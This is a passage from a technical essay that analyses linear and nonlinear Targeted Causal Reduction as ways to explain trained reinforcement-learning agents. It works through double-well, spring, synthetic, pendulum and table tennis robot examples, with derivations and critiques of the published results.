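So the more interesting fact is that a weighted sum of *early* variables can also separate the outcomes, and the equation of motion shows why. Close to the top of the hump, $4x^3$ is tiny compared with $8x$. At $x = -0.1$, for example, the two have sizes 0.004 and 0.8. Without the cubic term the equation is linear and easy to solve. The paper does not give the mass or the friction, so take $m = 1$ and $k = 2$ for easy arithmetic. The solution then depends on the sum

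$$s = \dot x + 4x$$

which grows in proportion to $e^{2t}$ and never changes sign unless something disturbs the ball. If $s$ is positive, the ball goes over to the right, and if it is negative, the ball falls back to the left. A ball at $x = -0.1$ needs a rightward speed of more than 0.4 to get across. Other values of $m$ and $k$ change the 4 and the rate of growth, but the boundary near the hump is always a straight line with positive weights on both position and velocity. The learned weights have the same signs.

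The growth of $s$ also explains why timing matters. A push adds the same amount to $s$ whenever it comes, but $s$ grows by a factor of 1.22 each time step, so a push that comes one step later has to be 22% stronger to reverse the outcome. Once the ball is at the bottom of a well, it needs a speed of at least 2.8 to get back over the hump, and pushes that large are very rare in the experiment. Shifts near the end of a run therefore make the ball wobble but almost never move it to the other well.

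A linear map can thus usefully separate two qualitatively different kinds of trajectory in a nonlinear system. This depends on whether the outcome reverses as the decisive variables grow. As the ball approaches the hump, more rightward speed always favours the right well. The final position is a very nonlinear function of that speed, almost a jump from one value to another, but it jumps in only one direction, so a single threshold is enough to separate the outcomes.

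### When more speed stops helping

This rule depends on the strong friction and on the ball's direction. A push to the right would slow a ball rolling left up the outer slope of its well, so the ball would turn back from a lower point and reach the hump with less speed. A weight on velocity at that time step would need the opposite sign. This hardly matters in the experiment, because the ball starts out moving right and its first approach to the hump normally decides the outcome.

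With weaker friction, a fast ball could cross the hump, run up the far slope, and roll back into the left well. A slow ball would then end on the left, a faster one on the right, and a still faster one on the left again. No single threshold on starting speed could separate the two outcomes, because the speeds that lead to the right well would lie between two ranges that lead to the left. *Friction Causing Unpredictability* (2015) studies a related case, in which a particle in a double well loses momentum in periodic kicks, and shows that particles with neighbouring starting states may end up in different wells.

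The ball's position late in the trajectory would still separate the outcomes in all these cases, so the full trajectories would remain linearly separable. But a researcher could not use a single weight on the starting speed to work out how hard to push the ball.

### Four weights on springs

A linear map can also succeed because the target is a weighted sum. Kekić and colleagues simulated four masses connected by springs and moving freely in a plane. The target was the speed of the masses' centre of mass along a diagonal. The spring forces are nonlinear in the positions, but they act in equal and opposite pairs, so they cancel when summed. The velocity of the centre of mass is the average of the individual velocities, weighted by mass.

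The researchers asked for two causes instead of one, and the method found the horizontal and vertical motion of the whole system. The weights in omega were proportional to the masses (0.5, 0.83, 0.17 and 1.5), as mechanics predicts. Speeding up the heaviest mass by one unit speeds up the centre of mass by half a unit, while doing the same to the lightest adds only about 0.06. The algorithm needed two additional penalties to keep the causes apart, one for using the same variables in both and one for putting all the weight on a single cause. Without these penalties, horizontal velocities late in the run appeared in both causes.

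Kekić and colleagues wrote in the same paper that the linear maps and Gaussian approximations make the method easier to interpret and compute but "may be too limiting for some complex simulations", and they called for more flexible versions. They also warned that the method needs many runs with interventions, which requires a lot of computation when each run is a large simulation.

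## Synthetic models with known answers, and the nonlinear method tested on them

Kekić and colleagues extended Targeted Causal Reduction to nTCR by allowing both tau and omega to be nonlinear, so a variable's effect on $Z$ can rise, level off or change direction. They kept the small Gaussian model, in which $Y = \alpha Z + \beta$ plus noise, so the relation between $Z$ and $Y$ is still linear.

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained policy, so the researchers first tested the method on artificial models whose correct tau and omega follow from a formula.

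### A straight link from Z to the target

The linear link makes the result easy to interpret. If $\alpha$ is positive, anything that raises $Z$ raises the expected return in proportion. The two maps contain all the nonlinearity. This restricts the model less than it seems to, because if the true relationship were $Y = g(Z)$ with a nonlinear $g$, one could define a new cause $Z' = g(Z)$, and the link would be linear again.

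The trick needs a tau that can be any function, and it can fail if tau has to be additive. For example, $(x_1 + x_2)^2$ is a curve applied to an additive sum, but it is not additive itself because it contains the interaction $2x_1x_2$. Kekić and colleagues accept that some applications may need a small model that is neither linear nor Gaussian, and warn that such a model would be harder to interpret.

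### Keeping Z bell-shaped

A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is always Gaussian, but a curved function of them usually is not. If $X$ is standard normal, $X^2$ is never negative and most of its values lie near zero. The consistency loss from linear TCR cannot detect such distortions, because in practice it compares only means, variances and covariances. For any distribution $p$ and any Gaussian $q$,

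$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_G) + \mathrm{KL}(p_G\,\|\,q)$$

where $p_G$ is the Gaussian with the same means and covariances as $p$. The algorithm computes only the second term. The first, which measures how far $p$ is from being Gaussian, drops out, and a flexible tau can make it large.

Estimating the missing term from samples is very difficult, so nTCR adds a penalty in its place:

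$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} + \eta\;\mathbb{E}_i\left[\int |F_i(z) - \Phi(z)|\,dz\right]$$

For each set of shifts $i$, the algorithm rescales the values of $Z$ to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. $F_i(z)$ is the share of rescaled values below $z$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the same share for a standard normal distribution. The integral is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is zero for a normal distribution and about 0.54 if half the values are at −1 and half at 1. Because of the rescaling, the penalty depends only on the shape of the distribution. With a finite sample, $F_i$ is a step function, which has no useful gradient for gradient descent, so the algorithm replaces each step with a steep S-curve.

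If an agent had two kinds of episode and $\tau$ gave one number to each kind, $Z$ would have two spikes. Kekić and colleagues consider a $Z$ with several peaks undesirable because it obscures the causal structure. But sometimes an agent's behaviour does fall into separate kinds, and the penalty then favours a map that blurs the distinction between them. The strength of the penalty, $\eta$, was 1 in the synthetic experiments and 10 for the pendulum.

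### From one weight to a strip of colour

A general neural network could serve as tau, but then one unreadable network would be explaining another. For agents, nTCR builds its maps from bell-shaped curves called Gaussian kernels:

$$Z = \sum_j \sum_t \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{j,t,k}\,\exp\left(-\frac{(x_{j,t} - \mu_{j,k})^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_{j,k}$ is the centre of kernel $k$ for variable $j$, and $\sigma_j$ the width of that variable's kernels. The researchers fix both before training, and the algorithm learns only the weights $w_{j,t,k}$. A kernel equals 1 when the variable is at its centre and falls to about 0.01 three widths away, so each value mainly activates the kernels near it.

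The pendulum maps use 128 kernels, with centres spaced evenly from the lowest to the highest value in the data. nTCR therefore has 128 weights for the angle at step 40, where a linear map has one. Each kernel's width is a sixteenth of the range, or 22.5 degrees for an angle that covers the full circle, and the map smooths away detail much finer than that. For the table tennis robot, limited memory allowed only 32 kernels, each with a narrower width of a thirty-second of the range.

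The weights can be displayed as heatmaps, one for each variable, so nobody has to read them all. For one variable at one time step, the sum over $k$ is a curve that gives the amount each possible value adds to $Z$. The height of the curve sets the colours along a narrow vertical strip, with the variable's lowest value at the bottom and its highest at the top. The strips for successive time steps are placed side by side to form the heatmap. In a linear map, every strip would shade steadily from one colour to the other, but a strip from nTCR can be red in the middle and blue at both ends. Omega has heatmaps of the same kind, with the size of the shift in place of the value.

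Kekić and colleagues state in their slides that the learned weights show which features matter most and when. The curves are more reliable than the weights because neighbouring kernels overlap heavily. In the pendulum maps, two neighbouring kernels with weights of 5 and −5 almost cancel, and together never change $Z$ by more than about 0.4. Adding a constant to one strip and subtracting it from another leaves $Z$ unchanged, so colour differences within a strip are meaningful, but a strip that is red all over is not evidence that the variable helps.

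Every kernel takes a single variable at a single time step, so the map is additive and misses interactions such as the one between a ball's side and spin. Omega's only inputs are the shifts, so even when it is a general network, it cannot show that a push helps only when the rod is on the left.

### When there can be only one exact map

With so much freedom, very different curved maps might fit equally well. Kekić and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions. They consider models of the form

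$$X_1 = f_1(X_1) + U_1 + i_1, \qquad X_0 = f_0(X_0, X_1) + U_0$$

$X_1$ lists the candidate causes, which for an agent are its states and actions, and $X_0$ lists the variables that define the target, which are the rewards. $X_1$ is on both sides of its equation because the causes can influence each other. The functions can be nonlinear, but the noise and the shifts must be additive, and the noise in the causes must be independent of the noise in the rewards. The proposition also requires that $\alpha$ is not zero and that the Fourier transform of $p$, the density of the noise in the causes, is nowhere zero. Under these conditions, if a pair of maps exactly reproduces the behaviour of $Z$ and $Y$ for every possible set of shifts, it is unique up to rescaling $Z$ or adding a constant.

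The proof uses only averages. Suppose two different taus are both exact. Since the link is straight, the mean of $Y$ determines the mean of $Z$, so once they are on the same scale, both taus must give the same mean under every shift. The noise and the shifts together determine all the causes. Let $\delta(v)$ be the difference between the two taus when noise plus shift equals $v$. A shift of $i$ slides the noise distribution along by $i$, so

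$$\int p(v - i)\,\delta(v)\,dv = 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

The integral is a moving average of $\delta$, weighted by the noise density. A Fourier transform breaks $\delta$ into waves of different frequencies, and the moving average multiplies each wave by a factor that depends only on $p$ and the frequency. All the products are zero, so if none of the factors is zero, $\delta$ must be zero and the two taus are the same.

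Uniform noise shows why the condition on $p$ is needed. With a single cause $X = U + i$, where $U$ is uniform between −1 and 1, $\sin(\pi x)$ averages to zero for every shift $i$, because it completes exactly one cycle over any interval of length 2. Adding it to tau therefore does not change the mean in any experiment.

Gaussian noise meets the condition, but only barely for high-frequency waves. If $U$ is standard normal, the moving average shrinks $\sin(\pi x)$ to 0.7% of its height and $\sin(2\pi x)$ to about three billionths. In theory, an analyst could detect both errors from the means, but the second changes the means too little for any experiment to measure. The analyst would have to rely on the variances and covariances in the loss, which the proof does not use.

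### A class of models with an exact map

The uniqueness result applies only if an exact pair of maps exists. A second proposition describes a class of models for which one does. All the noise must be Gaussian, and the rewards and the target must have the form

$$X_0 = h_0(X_0) + B\,(X_1 - f_1(X_1)) + U_0, \qquad Y = a^\top (X_0 - h_0(X_0))$$

where $h_0$ is any function, $B$ is a matrix of fixed numbers and $a$ is a vector of fixed numbers. The exact maps are then

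$$\tau(x) = a^\top B\,(x - f_1(x)), \qquad \omega(i) = a^\top B\,i$$

The expression $x - f_1(x)$ subtracts from each cause the part that the other causes account for, leaving the variable's own noise plus its shift. $Z$ is therefore a weighted sum of Gaussian noise and shifts, and omega is linear even though tau can be curved.

Here is a small model from this class, with two causes:

$$X_1 = U_1 + i_1, \qquad X_2 = X_1^2 + U_2 + i_2, \qquad Y = 3X_1 + 2(X_2 - X_1^2) + U_0$$

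From here on, subscripts number single variables. The exact maps are $\tau = 3x_1 + 2x_2 - 2x_1^2$ and $\omega = 3i_1 + 2i_2$. For a given $x_2$, $\tau$ is an upside-down U in $x_1$ that peaks at 0.75. Yet adding one unit to $X_1$ raises the mean of $Y$ by 3, wherever $X_1$ started. Both maps are correct. The U appears when comparing runs with the same $X_2$, but shifting $X_1$ also changes $X_2$, and the two effects of the squared term cancel. Someone who used $\tau$ to decide how far to raise $X_1$ would stop at 0.75, even though raising it further would still increase the mean of $Y$.

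If all the noise in this model has a variance of 1 and there are no shifts, the best linear fit to $Y$ has weights of 3 on $x_1$ and 2/3 on $x_2$, which is only a third of $x_2$'s true weight. The linear fit accounts for 74% of the variance, against 93% for the exact tau.

### Ten random models

For their main synthetic test, Kekić and colleagues drew ten random models from this class, each with nine causes and one target variable. They used small random neural networks for the nonlinear dependences among the causes and drew the entries of $B$ from a standard normal distribution. They shifted all nine causes, and both the shifts and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. For each model they generated $10^7$ sets of shifts and 1,024 samples per set, about ten billion in all. Tau and omega were general neural networks with eight hidden layers of 256 units, because the aim was to check the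 theory, not to produce readable maps. Each training run took about 48 hours.

To score a learned map, the researchers computed the learned $Z$ and the true $Z$ for the same samples and removed any difference in mean and scale, since the theory does not determine either. Up to a constant factor, their score equals $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between the learned and true $Z$. This is a demanding measure, since even a correlation of 0.99 gives 0.14. During training, the consistency loss fell to nearly zero and both maps converged to the true ones.

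The result is good evidence that the training procedure finds the exact solution when one exists, given plentiful data and sufficiently flexible networks. The test did not include the kernel maps. Where a random network combines several causes, the true tau contains interactions, so no additive map could have matched it. Because the true omega is linear in every model of this class, the experiment could not show whether nTCR recovers a nonlinear one.

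A linear omega would also have been enough here, so a comparison with linear TCR would be useful, but the July 2025 version of the paper has none for these models. Kekić and colleagues presented a later version at ICLR. According to a machine-written summary of it on the site Paper Notes, the loss for linear TCR also converges but stays higher. That is plausible, since the true tau is curved. But the summary doesn't give the size of the gap or any scores for the linear maps, so we can't tell how close the linear omega came to the true one.

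### What goes wrong with weak shifts

In a second experiment, Kekić and colleagues varied the strength of the shifts and switched the penalty on and off. They used models with three variables, kept the noise constant, gave the shifts a variance of 0.1, 1 or 10, and averaged the results over ten random models. Weaker shifts made the true maps harder to recover. The penalty improved recovery substantially at a variance of 0.1 and made little difference at 1 and 10. In a model with weak shifts and no penalty, the learned $Z$ had several peaks because the flexible tau had reduced the loss by distorting the distribution of $Z$.

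Counting parameters shows how this can happen. The small model has five adjustable numbers: the mean and variance of $Z$, the slope and intercept of the link, and the variance of the noise in $Y$. In runs without shifts, the Gaussian loss also compares five numbers: two means, two variances and one covariance. The small model can match these for any tau, so every tau gives a loss of zero, and only the shifts provide evidence for one tau over another.

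Suppose the correct map for a single cause with standard normal noise is $\tau(x) = x$, and a wrong map adds $x^2 - 1$. The extra term has a mean of zero in undisturbed runs and $i^2$ under a shift of $i$. The average error in the mean is therefore 0.1 when the shift variance is 0.1, and 10 when it is 10. The penalty can detect the wrong map without any shifts, because the distribution of $x + x^2 - 1$ is already strongly skewed. This explains why the penalty is most useful when the shifts provide little information.

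Shifts that never occur are a worse problem than weak ones. Kekić and colleagues prove that the Gaussian loss is enough to identify tau if shifts of every size are possible and the average loss over them is exactly zero. But real experiments sample only finitely many shifts. The researchers conjecture that if some range of shifts never occurs and one pair of maps brings the loss to zero, infinitely many other pairs do too.

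Their argument runs the uniqueness proof backwards. The researchers choose a function of the shift that is zero for every shift in the experiment and nonzero somewhere else. They then undo the smoothing by the noise to find the $\delta$ whose moving average is that function. Adding this $\delta$ to tau does not change any mean the experiment could have measured. The variances must also match. The researchers expect that some of the infinitely many candidates meet this requirement but have not proved it, so they call the statement a conjecture.

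Linear TCR has a stronger guarantee on this point. Kekić and colleagues showed in 2024 that, for a linear system, observing the undisturbed system and as many linearly independent sets of shifts as there are shifted variables is enough to determine the map. For nine causes, nine sets of shifts are enough, provided the experimenter can sample each as often as necessary. A linear map has one unknown per variable, so a finite number of equations determines it, but an arbitrary curve has infinitely many unknowns. A kernel map falls in between because it has a finite number of weights, but its overlapping kernels can still produce many maps that are hard to tell apart with limited data.

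### From synthetic models to trained agents

Trained agents violate several conditions of the uniqueness result. The result requires shifts to every candidate cause, including the states, but the researchers shift only the actions. In the four-variable chain of the previous section, shifting only some of the causes left two different maps with zero loss, and this can happen in many more ways with curved maps.

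The result also requires every cause to have its own noise. In a simulator with deterministic physics, the current state and action fix the next state exactly. If a rod's next angle is $\theta' = \theta + hv$, the sum $\theta' - \theta - hv$ is zero in every episode, with or without shifts to the torque. Adding a hundred times this sum to tau would add strong gradients to the heatmaps without changing $Z$ in any episode. Linear maps have the same problem. Weight decay in the training procedure favours small weights and so tends to exclude such extreme maps, but this preference is not evidence about causes.

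A model with a U-shaped response to shifts may have no exact pair of maps. Take one cause, $X = U + i$ with standard normal $U$, and the target $Y = -X^2$ plus noise. This model satisfies the assumptions about the equations and the noise, but a shift changes the spread of $Y$, which cannot happen in the small model. The variance of $X^2$ is $2 + 4i^2$, which rises from 2 without a shift to 18 under a shift of 2 because the curve is steeper further from its peak. The uniqueness result therefore does not apply. Neither does the existence result, which covers only a class of models in which the mean of $Y$ responds linearly to shifts.

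nTCR could still produce a useful approximation here. With $\tau = -x^2$ and $\omega = -i^2$, the small model predicts the right mean for every shift, which no linear omega can do. But no theorem singles out this solution, and the penalty counts against it because $-X^2$ is heavily skewed. The skew may matter less in a long episode, where $Z$ adds up many terms. The theory thus covers a tau that is U-shaped in the states, as in the model with two causes, but not a return that falls whichever way the experimenter pushes, as it did for the linear controller. Kekić and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for a limited class of models and leave wider ones to future work.

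The strength of the shifts is also a compromise, because strong shifts carry more information but change the behaviour that the analyst wants to explain. For the agents, the researchers chose the strength beyond which the return would begin to fall significantly. They also had less data for the agents, with 100,000 sets of shifts and 100 episodes per set. They had used a hundred times as many sets for the models with nine causes, although each pendulum episode has 75 shifted torques. A heatmap for a trained agent therefore needs checking against the agent's actual episodes.

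## Two pendulum policies, one that linear weights misread and one they explain

Kekić and colleagues applied both versions of TCR to two pendulum policies, Policy A and Policy B. They trained both policies with the default settings of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. Training ran for a million time steps, or 5,000 episodes, and took 50 minutes on one processor. The agent received the task's standard reward, which penalizes the squares of the angle, the velocity and the torque.

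To explain each policy, the researchers drew 100,000 sets of random shifts and ran 100 episodes with each. That makes ten million episodes per policy, 2,000 times as many as the agent needed for its training. They shifted the torque only in the first 75 steps and used the sum of the later rewards $R_t$ as the target:

$$Y = \sum_{t=76}^{200} R_t$$

A shifted torque therefore can affect $Y$ only through the rod's angle and velocity when the shifts stop, never through the reward's torque term. The heatmaps cover about the same 75 steps, each with an angle, a velocity and a torque, so each map has roughly 225 variables. Linear TCR therefore has about 225 weights, and nTCR has nearly 29,000.

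The shifts were large compared with the torques the agent can use, although the paper calls them small. In the slides by Kekić and colleagues, the vertical axis of the omega heatmaps covers the range of shifts in the data, from −7.65 to 7.51, while the environment allows only torques between −2 and 2. The most extreme of 7.5 million draws from a normal distribution usually lies a little over five standard deviations from the mean, so the shifts probably had a standard deviation of about 1.4. With that standard deviation, the shift alone exceeds the torque limit about one time in six, even when the policy applies no torque. The maps therefore describe policies under heavy disturbance in the first 75 steps.

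### Policy A does better on one side

Angles are positive when the rod points to the left and negative when it points to the right. Two groups of trajectories stand out in the nTCR map for Policy A: rods that start at the lower right and swing clockwise, which raise $Z$, and rods that start at the lower left and swing counterclockwise, which lower it. Kekić and colleagues conclude that the agent performs better when the rod swings clockwise, which they find surprising because the starting angles are uniformly distributed and the task is the same in a mirror. The bias must come from the policy, since PPO does not force a neural network to treat mirror images alike.

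The researchers checked the finding by comparing average returns for two ranges of starting angle.

| Starting angle | Side | Mean return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-3\pi/4$ to $-\pi/4$ | Right | −28.01 | 0.04 |
| $\pi/4$ to $3\pi/4$ | Left | −30.38 | 0.04 |

The difference of 2.37 is more than 40 times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. But it is small compared with the variation among episodes. If the averages use all ten million episodes, about 2.5 million start in each range, and a standard error of 0.04 implies a standard deviation of about 63. If they use only the tenth of the data the researchers set aside for testing, the standard deviation is about 20. In both cases, the starting side accounts for less than 1% of the variation in return between these episodes.

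The check also tests something slightly different from what the map shows. The map highlights rods that start in the lower corners, but half of each range in the check lies above the horizontal. The check also groups rods by starting position rather than swing direction. The results show that Policy A does better from the right than from the left, which supports the claim about clockwise swings but doesn't prove it.

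An appendix plots the ten test episodes with the highest predicted returns and the ten with the lowest. Both groups fit the description well, with the pendulum moving clockwise from the right in the highest ten and counterclockwise from the left in the lowest ten. But the researchers picked these episodes using nTCR's own predictions, so the plot illustrates the map and is not independent evidence for it.

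### What the linear weights for Policy A mean

Linear TCR gives Policy A mostly negative weights on angle and torque in the second half of the map. The weights in the first half are unstable and have no clear pattern. The weights on angular velocity are close to zero, except for a positive peak at the last time step that the researchers call unexplained. They conclude that the linear model entirely fails to capture the difference between clockwise and counterclockwise swings.

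They also credit the linear map with one correct finding. In their reading, the negative late weights show that deviations from the upright position and large corrective torques go with lower returns. A linear weight cannot express this. The slope from $Z$ to the return is positive for Policy A (5.68), so a negative weight on the angle lowers the estimated return when the rod leans left and raises it by the same amount for an equal lean to the right. A negative weight on torque lowers the estimate for counterclockwise pushes and raises it for clockwise ones, however large they are. If deviations in both directions were equally harmful, the weight would be zero, as it was for the linear controller.

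The late weights therefore describe an asymmetry between left and right, the kind of pattern the linear map is supposed to have missed, though it may not be the same asymmetry that nTCR found. The torque weights agree with nTCR's result, since clockwise pushes go with higher returns. The angle weights are harder to reconcile with it, because a rod that swings clockwise from the lower right passes the bottom and comes up on the left, where a negative weight on the angle lowers the predicted return.

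The researchers' reading, that Policy A should stay upright and push gently, adds nothing to what is already clear from the reward formula. Reading the signs literally shows that the policy does better on one side, but not that this difference comes from where the rod starts.

### Policy B tips over in one direction

For Policy B the two methods agree. The omega map of nTCR shows that shifting the torque towards more negative values would raise the return, especially towards the end of the shifted period. Linear TCR's omega map shows the same effect, and its tau map has strongly negative weights on torque at the start and roughly neutral ones in the second half, so episodes with counterclockwise torque early on tend to turn out worse.

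In the recorded episodes, Policy B does not reliably hold the rod upright. The rod tips to the left, and the policy then applies counterclockwise torque, which sends it down through the bottom and up the other side in a full rotation. A clockwise push at the top would have kept it from falling. The constants in the two linear models suggest how much this fault lowers the return. At $Z = 0$, the estimated return is −28.5 for Policy A and −115.0 for Policy B. The slopes, 5.68 and 94.04, can't be compared this way because the scale of $Z$ is arbitrary and can differ between the models.

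The agreement between the methods is not strong evidence in itself, since both were trained on the same episodes with much the same loss. The recorded falls are better evidence, because they show a fault that the recommended shift would plausibly correct. To measure how much the shift would help, one could run Policy B with a small constant clockwise torque added and record the return. Because omega is linear, it also sets no limit on the clockwise torque, although too much would tip the rod over to the right.

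Policy B's fault is visible in the linear weights because the policy is lopsided. The rod keeps falling in the same direction, so the same correction helps each time. If it fell to the left in half the episodes and to the right in the other half, the useful correction would depend on the side and cancel out in the average, as it did for the linear controller.

### Are Policy A's classes linearly separable?

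Policy A is also lopsided, which should help a linear map separate clockwise from counterclockwise motion. Kekić and colleagues give these two motions as their example of classes "that are not linearly separable", but they report no test of separability, and the example appears to be wrong.

In the paper's check, one group of rods starts at angles between $\pi/4$ and $3\pi/4$ and the other between $-3\pi/4$ and $-\pi/4$. The starting angle is one of the variables in the map, so a linear rule with a weight of 1 on that angle, a weight of 0 on every other variable and a threshold of zero puts every rod in the correct group.

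Linear weights can also separate the rods by the direction of their swing. A rod's net rotation is the sum of its angular velocities over all time steps, multiplied by the length of a step. A rod that starts level on the right and swings up clockwise rotates by −270 degrees, and its mirror image on the left rotates by +270 degrees. Equal weights on all the angular velocities therefore separate the two classes, again with a threshold of zero. This works even if a rod rocks back and forth on the way, as long as its net rotation defines its class.

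Other ways of grouping the episodes would support the paper's claim better. Suppose one class contains episodes in which the rod is upright and steady at step 75, and the other contains episodes in which it has fallen to either side. A fall to the left and its mirror image on the right average out to an upright rod, so no weighted sum of the raw variables can separate the classes. But this grouping is based on how well the episode goes, not on whether the rod swings clockwise or counterclockwise.

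A single weight can also relate the starting side to the return. The angle rises by $\pi$ between the centres of the right-hand and left-hand ranges, and the mean return falls by 2.37, or about 0.75 per radian. If all rods started in these two ranges, a straight line fitted to their returns would slope downwards and show the bias.

### Why the linear map may have missed the bias

If linearity does not prevent a map from showing the bias, linear TCR must have failed to show it clearly for some other reason. The experiment's design suggests several, but these are inferences that Kekić and colleagues did not test.

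Rods can start anywhere on the circle, and a rod that starts near the top probably earns a higher return than one that starts near the bottom. Plotted against starting angle, the return is then roughly an upside-down U plus the difference between the left and right sides. The U makes a straight line fit less well, but it doesn't affect the line's slope because the starts are symmetric. The slope depends only on the difference between left and right, so it still shows the bias.

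The slope could still be zero if starting on the left were better elsewhere on the circle, and the paper gives average returns only for the two side ranges. For example, if the starting side made no difference within 45 degrees of the top, but rods starting within 45 degrees of the bottom did better from the left by 2.7, the bottom range would cancel the effect of the side ranges and the line would be flat. This seems unlikely because nTCR found the same advantage for the lower right, but it is consistent with the published numbers.

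**The jump at the bottom.** In the Farama Foundation's coordinates, $-\pi$ and $\pi$ meet at the bottom, where the angle jumps from one to the other although the rod moves smoothly. A rod that starts level on the right and swings clockwise has these angles:

$$-\tfrac{\pi}{2} \;\to\; -\pi \;\;\text{(jump)}\;\; \pi \;\to\; \tfrac{\pi}{2} \;\to\; 0$$

Its mirror image has the same angles with opposite signs. At the first step, a negative angle identifies the rods that will do better, but once the rods have crossed the bottom, a positive angle does. Rods that start in different places cross at different times, so for a while the better and worse groups each include positive and negative angles.

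The weight that would best express the bias therefore starts negative, shrinks to zero and turns positive during the first swing. On a chart of weights, this could easily look like the unstable early pattern the researchers describe. nTCR works better because its curves can give −3 and −1.5 different effects at the same time step, which distinguishes a rod near the bottom from one level with the pivot.

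This problem comes from the choice of variables, not from the pendulum. The agent's inputs, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, vary continuously, and a linear map could use $\sin\theta$ to tell which side the pendulum is on and $\cos\theta$ to tell how far it is from the top.

The angle is almost the same at neighbouring time steps, such as 10 and 11. Weights of 3 and −2 on these two angles therefore give nearly the same $Z$ as weights of 0 and 1, and a small change in the data can switch the fit from one pair to the other. Only the sum of the two weights has a stable meaning, but a reader sees each weight separately.

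Correlation can also give a large weight to an irrelevant variable. Suppose the return depends only on the starting side, one variable records the side plus some random sway, and another records only the sway. The best weights are 1 and −1, because subtracting the second variable removes the sway from the first. The second variable, called a suppressor, has no connection with the return, but a reader would think from its negative weight that it lowers the return. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) concludes that when the inputs mix a signal with distractors, the distractors largely determine the direction of the weight vector. The weights alone then do not show which part of the input carries the signal.

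Conversely, informative variables may receive small or zero weights, as *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) points out for linear models of brain activity. Some penalties on weight size make the fitted model keep only one of several equally informative variables. Dozens of angles in a pendulum episode carry information about the starting side, so a low weight on any one of them is weak evidence that the side doesn't matter.

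After step 75 the policy chooses its torques from the rod's current angle and velocity alone, so the earlier part of the episode can affect $Y$ only through the angle and velocity when the shifts stop. In the four-variable chain, tau put all its weight on the variable next to the target and none on the one where the effect began. Here the state when the shifts stop corresponds to the variable next to the target, and the starting angle corresponds to the one where the effect began.

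If the linear maps cover the same 75 steps as the nonlinear ones, that could explain why the velocity weights peak at the last time step and why the early weights show no clear bias. A tau map that ignored the starting side would not be a mistake, because tau is not designed to trace an effect back to its origin. Omega does that, but only for variables that receive shifts, and the researchers never shifted the starting angle.

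Tau may also be poorly determined, because the shifts reach the later rewards only through angles and velocities that are never shifted. Kekić and colleagues proved in 2024 that in linear systems this always leaves at least two tau maps with zero loss. Their proof does not cover the pendulum, which is nonlinear.

nTCR's map usefully shows the bias, but the consistency loss does not guarantee that it will do so for another policy. Each set of shifts has 100 episodes with random starts, so the difference between left and right starts is part of the variation within every set. The small model has a noise term for variation in $Y$ that $Z$ does not account for, and the loss has no penalty for leaving the difference there. Ordinary least squares would use the starting side if doing so improved its predictions.

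### Tests that would decide between the explanations

The researchers' stored episodes would be enough to test all four explanations without any new training of the agent.

| Possible reason | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The difference between the sides changes direction around the circle | Plot the mean return against the starting angle | The sides differ, but the best straight line is flat |
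| The angle jumps at the bottom | Refit linear TCR with $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ | The early weights become steady and show the better side |
| Neighbouring time steps are correlated | Refit on separate halves of the data | The weights change, but each variable's covariance with $Z$ stays the same |
| The last state carries the effect | Refit with the first angle as the only state variable | The first angle gets a clearly negative weight |

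The covariance in the third test comes from a remedy that Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014. As *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains, it replaces the weight of each variable by the covariance between that variable and the output of the linear model:

$$a_j = \operatorname{Cov}(x_j, Z)$$

In the sway example, the covariance is positive for the variable that records the side and zero for the suppressor. For two nearly identical angles, the weight pairs (3, −2) and (0, 1) give almost the same covariances, so the result no longer depends on how the fit divides the weight between them. For Policy A's linear map, a clearly negative covariance between the first angle and $Z$ would mean that the map captured the bias even though its weights don't show it, while a covariance near zero would mean that $Z$ does not track the starting side.

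Covariance can also miss a U-shaped effect, because a variable with a symmetric effect can have zero covariance with the return. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* suggests interpreting a model's prediction accuracy rather than its weights. The appendix gives no measure of accuracy for the linear maps. Comparing their overall accuracy would barely reveal the bias, because the starting side accounts for so little of the variation between episodes. It would be better to check whether the difference between each map's average predictions for left and right starts is close to 2.37.

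The simplest test, which needs neither version of TCR, is to fit a straight line to the return across all starts, with the starting angle as the only variable. A clearly negative slope would show that one linear weight can express Policy A's bias. Linear TCR would then have failed because of how it chose its weights or which variables it received, and a better linear method might have found the bias. A flat line would support Kekić and colleagues' view that the effect of the angle is too nonlinear for one weight, though the two groups in their check would still be linearly separable.

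## A table tennis robot and the difference between when and which values

The pendulum has only three variables at each time step, so a reader can guess part of the explanation from the reward formula. Kekić and colleagues also applied both versions of TCR to a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm returns table tennis balls. This task has 30 variables at each time step.

### The arm, the ball and the reward

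The simulation imitates a real arm called PAMY2, which was designed to move fast without hitting hard in a collision. *Safe & Accurate at Speed with Tendons* (Guist, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. The arm has four joints and is about the size of a human arm. Its muscles are air-filled tubes that contract when the pressure inside them rises. They sit at the base and pull on tendons, so the moving parts weigh only about 1.3 kg. Each muscle can pull but not push, so each joint needs two, and the arm has eight.

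The task comes from *Learning to Play Table Tennis From Scratch using Muscular Robots* (Büchler, Guist and colleagues, 2020), which used an earlier version of the arm. The state consists of 22 numbers: four joint angles, four joint velocities, eight muscle pressures, and the position and velocity of the ball in three dimensions. The action is a change in the desired pressure of each muscle.

In the simulation, a ball gun launches a ball towards the arm. The episode ends when the racket hits the ball, typically between steps 90 and 100. If the racket misses, the episode ends when the ball falls below the height of the table, typically between steps 125 and 135. The agent gets a single reward at the end, which is therefore also the return. For a hit it is

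$$R = \max\left(1 - \left(\frac{d}{3}\right)^{3/4},\; -0.2\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres between the ball's landing point and the centre of the opponent's side. A ball that lands on the target earns 1, and a ball that lands a metre away earns about 0.56. For a miss, the reward is minus the smallest distance between ball and racket, so missing by 10 cm gives −0.1. Middle values are best throughout this task, since the ball can land too short or too long and the racket can be too high or too low.

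### Ten million strokes

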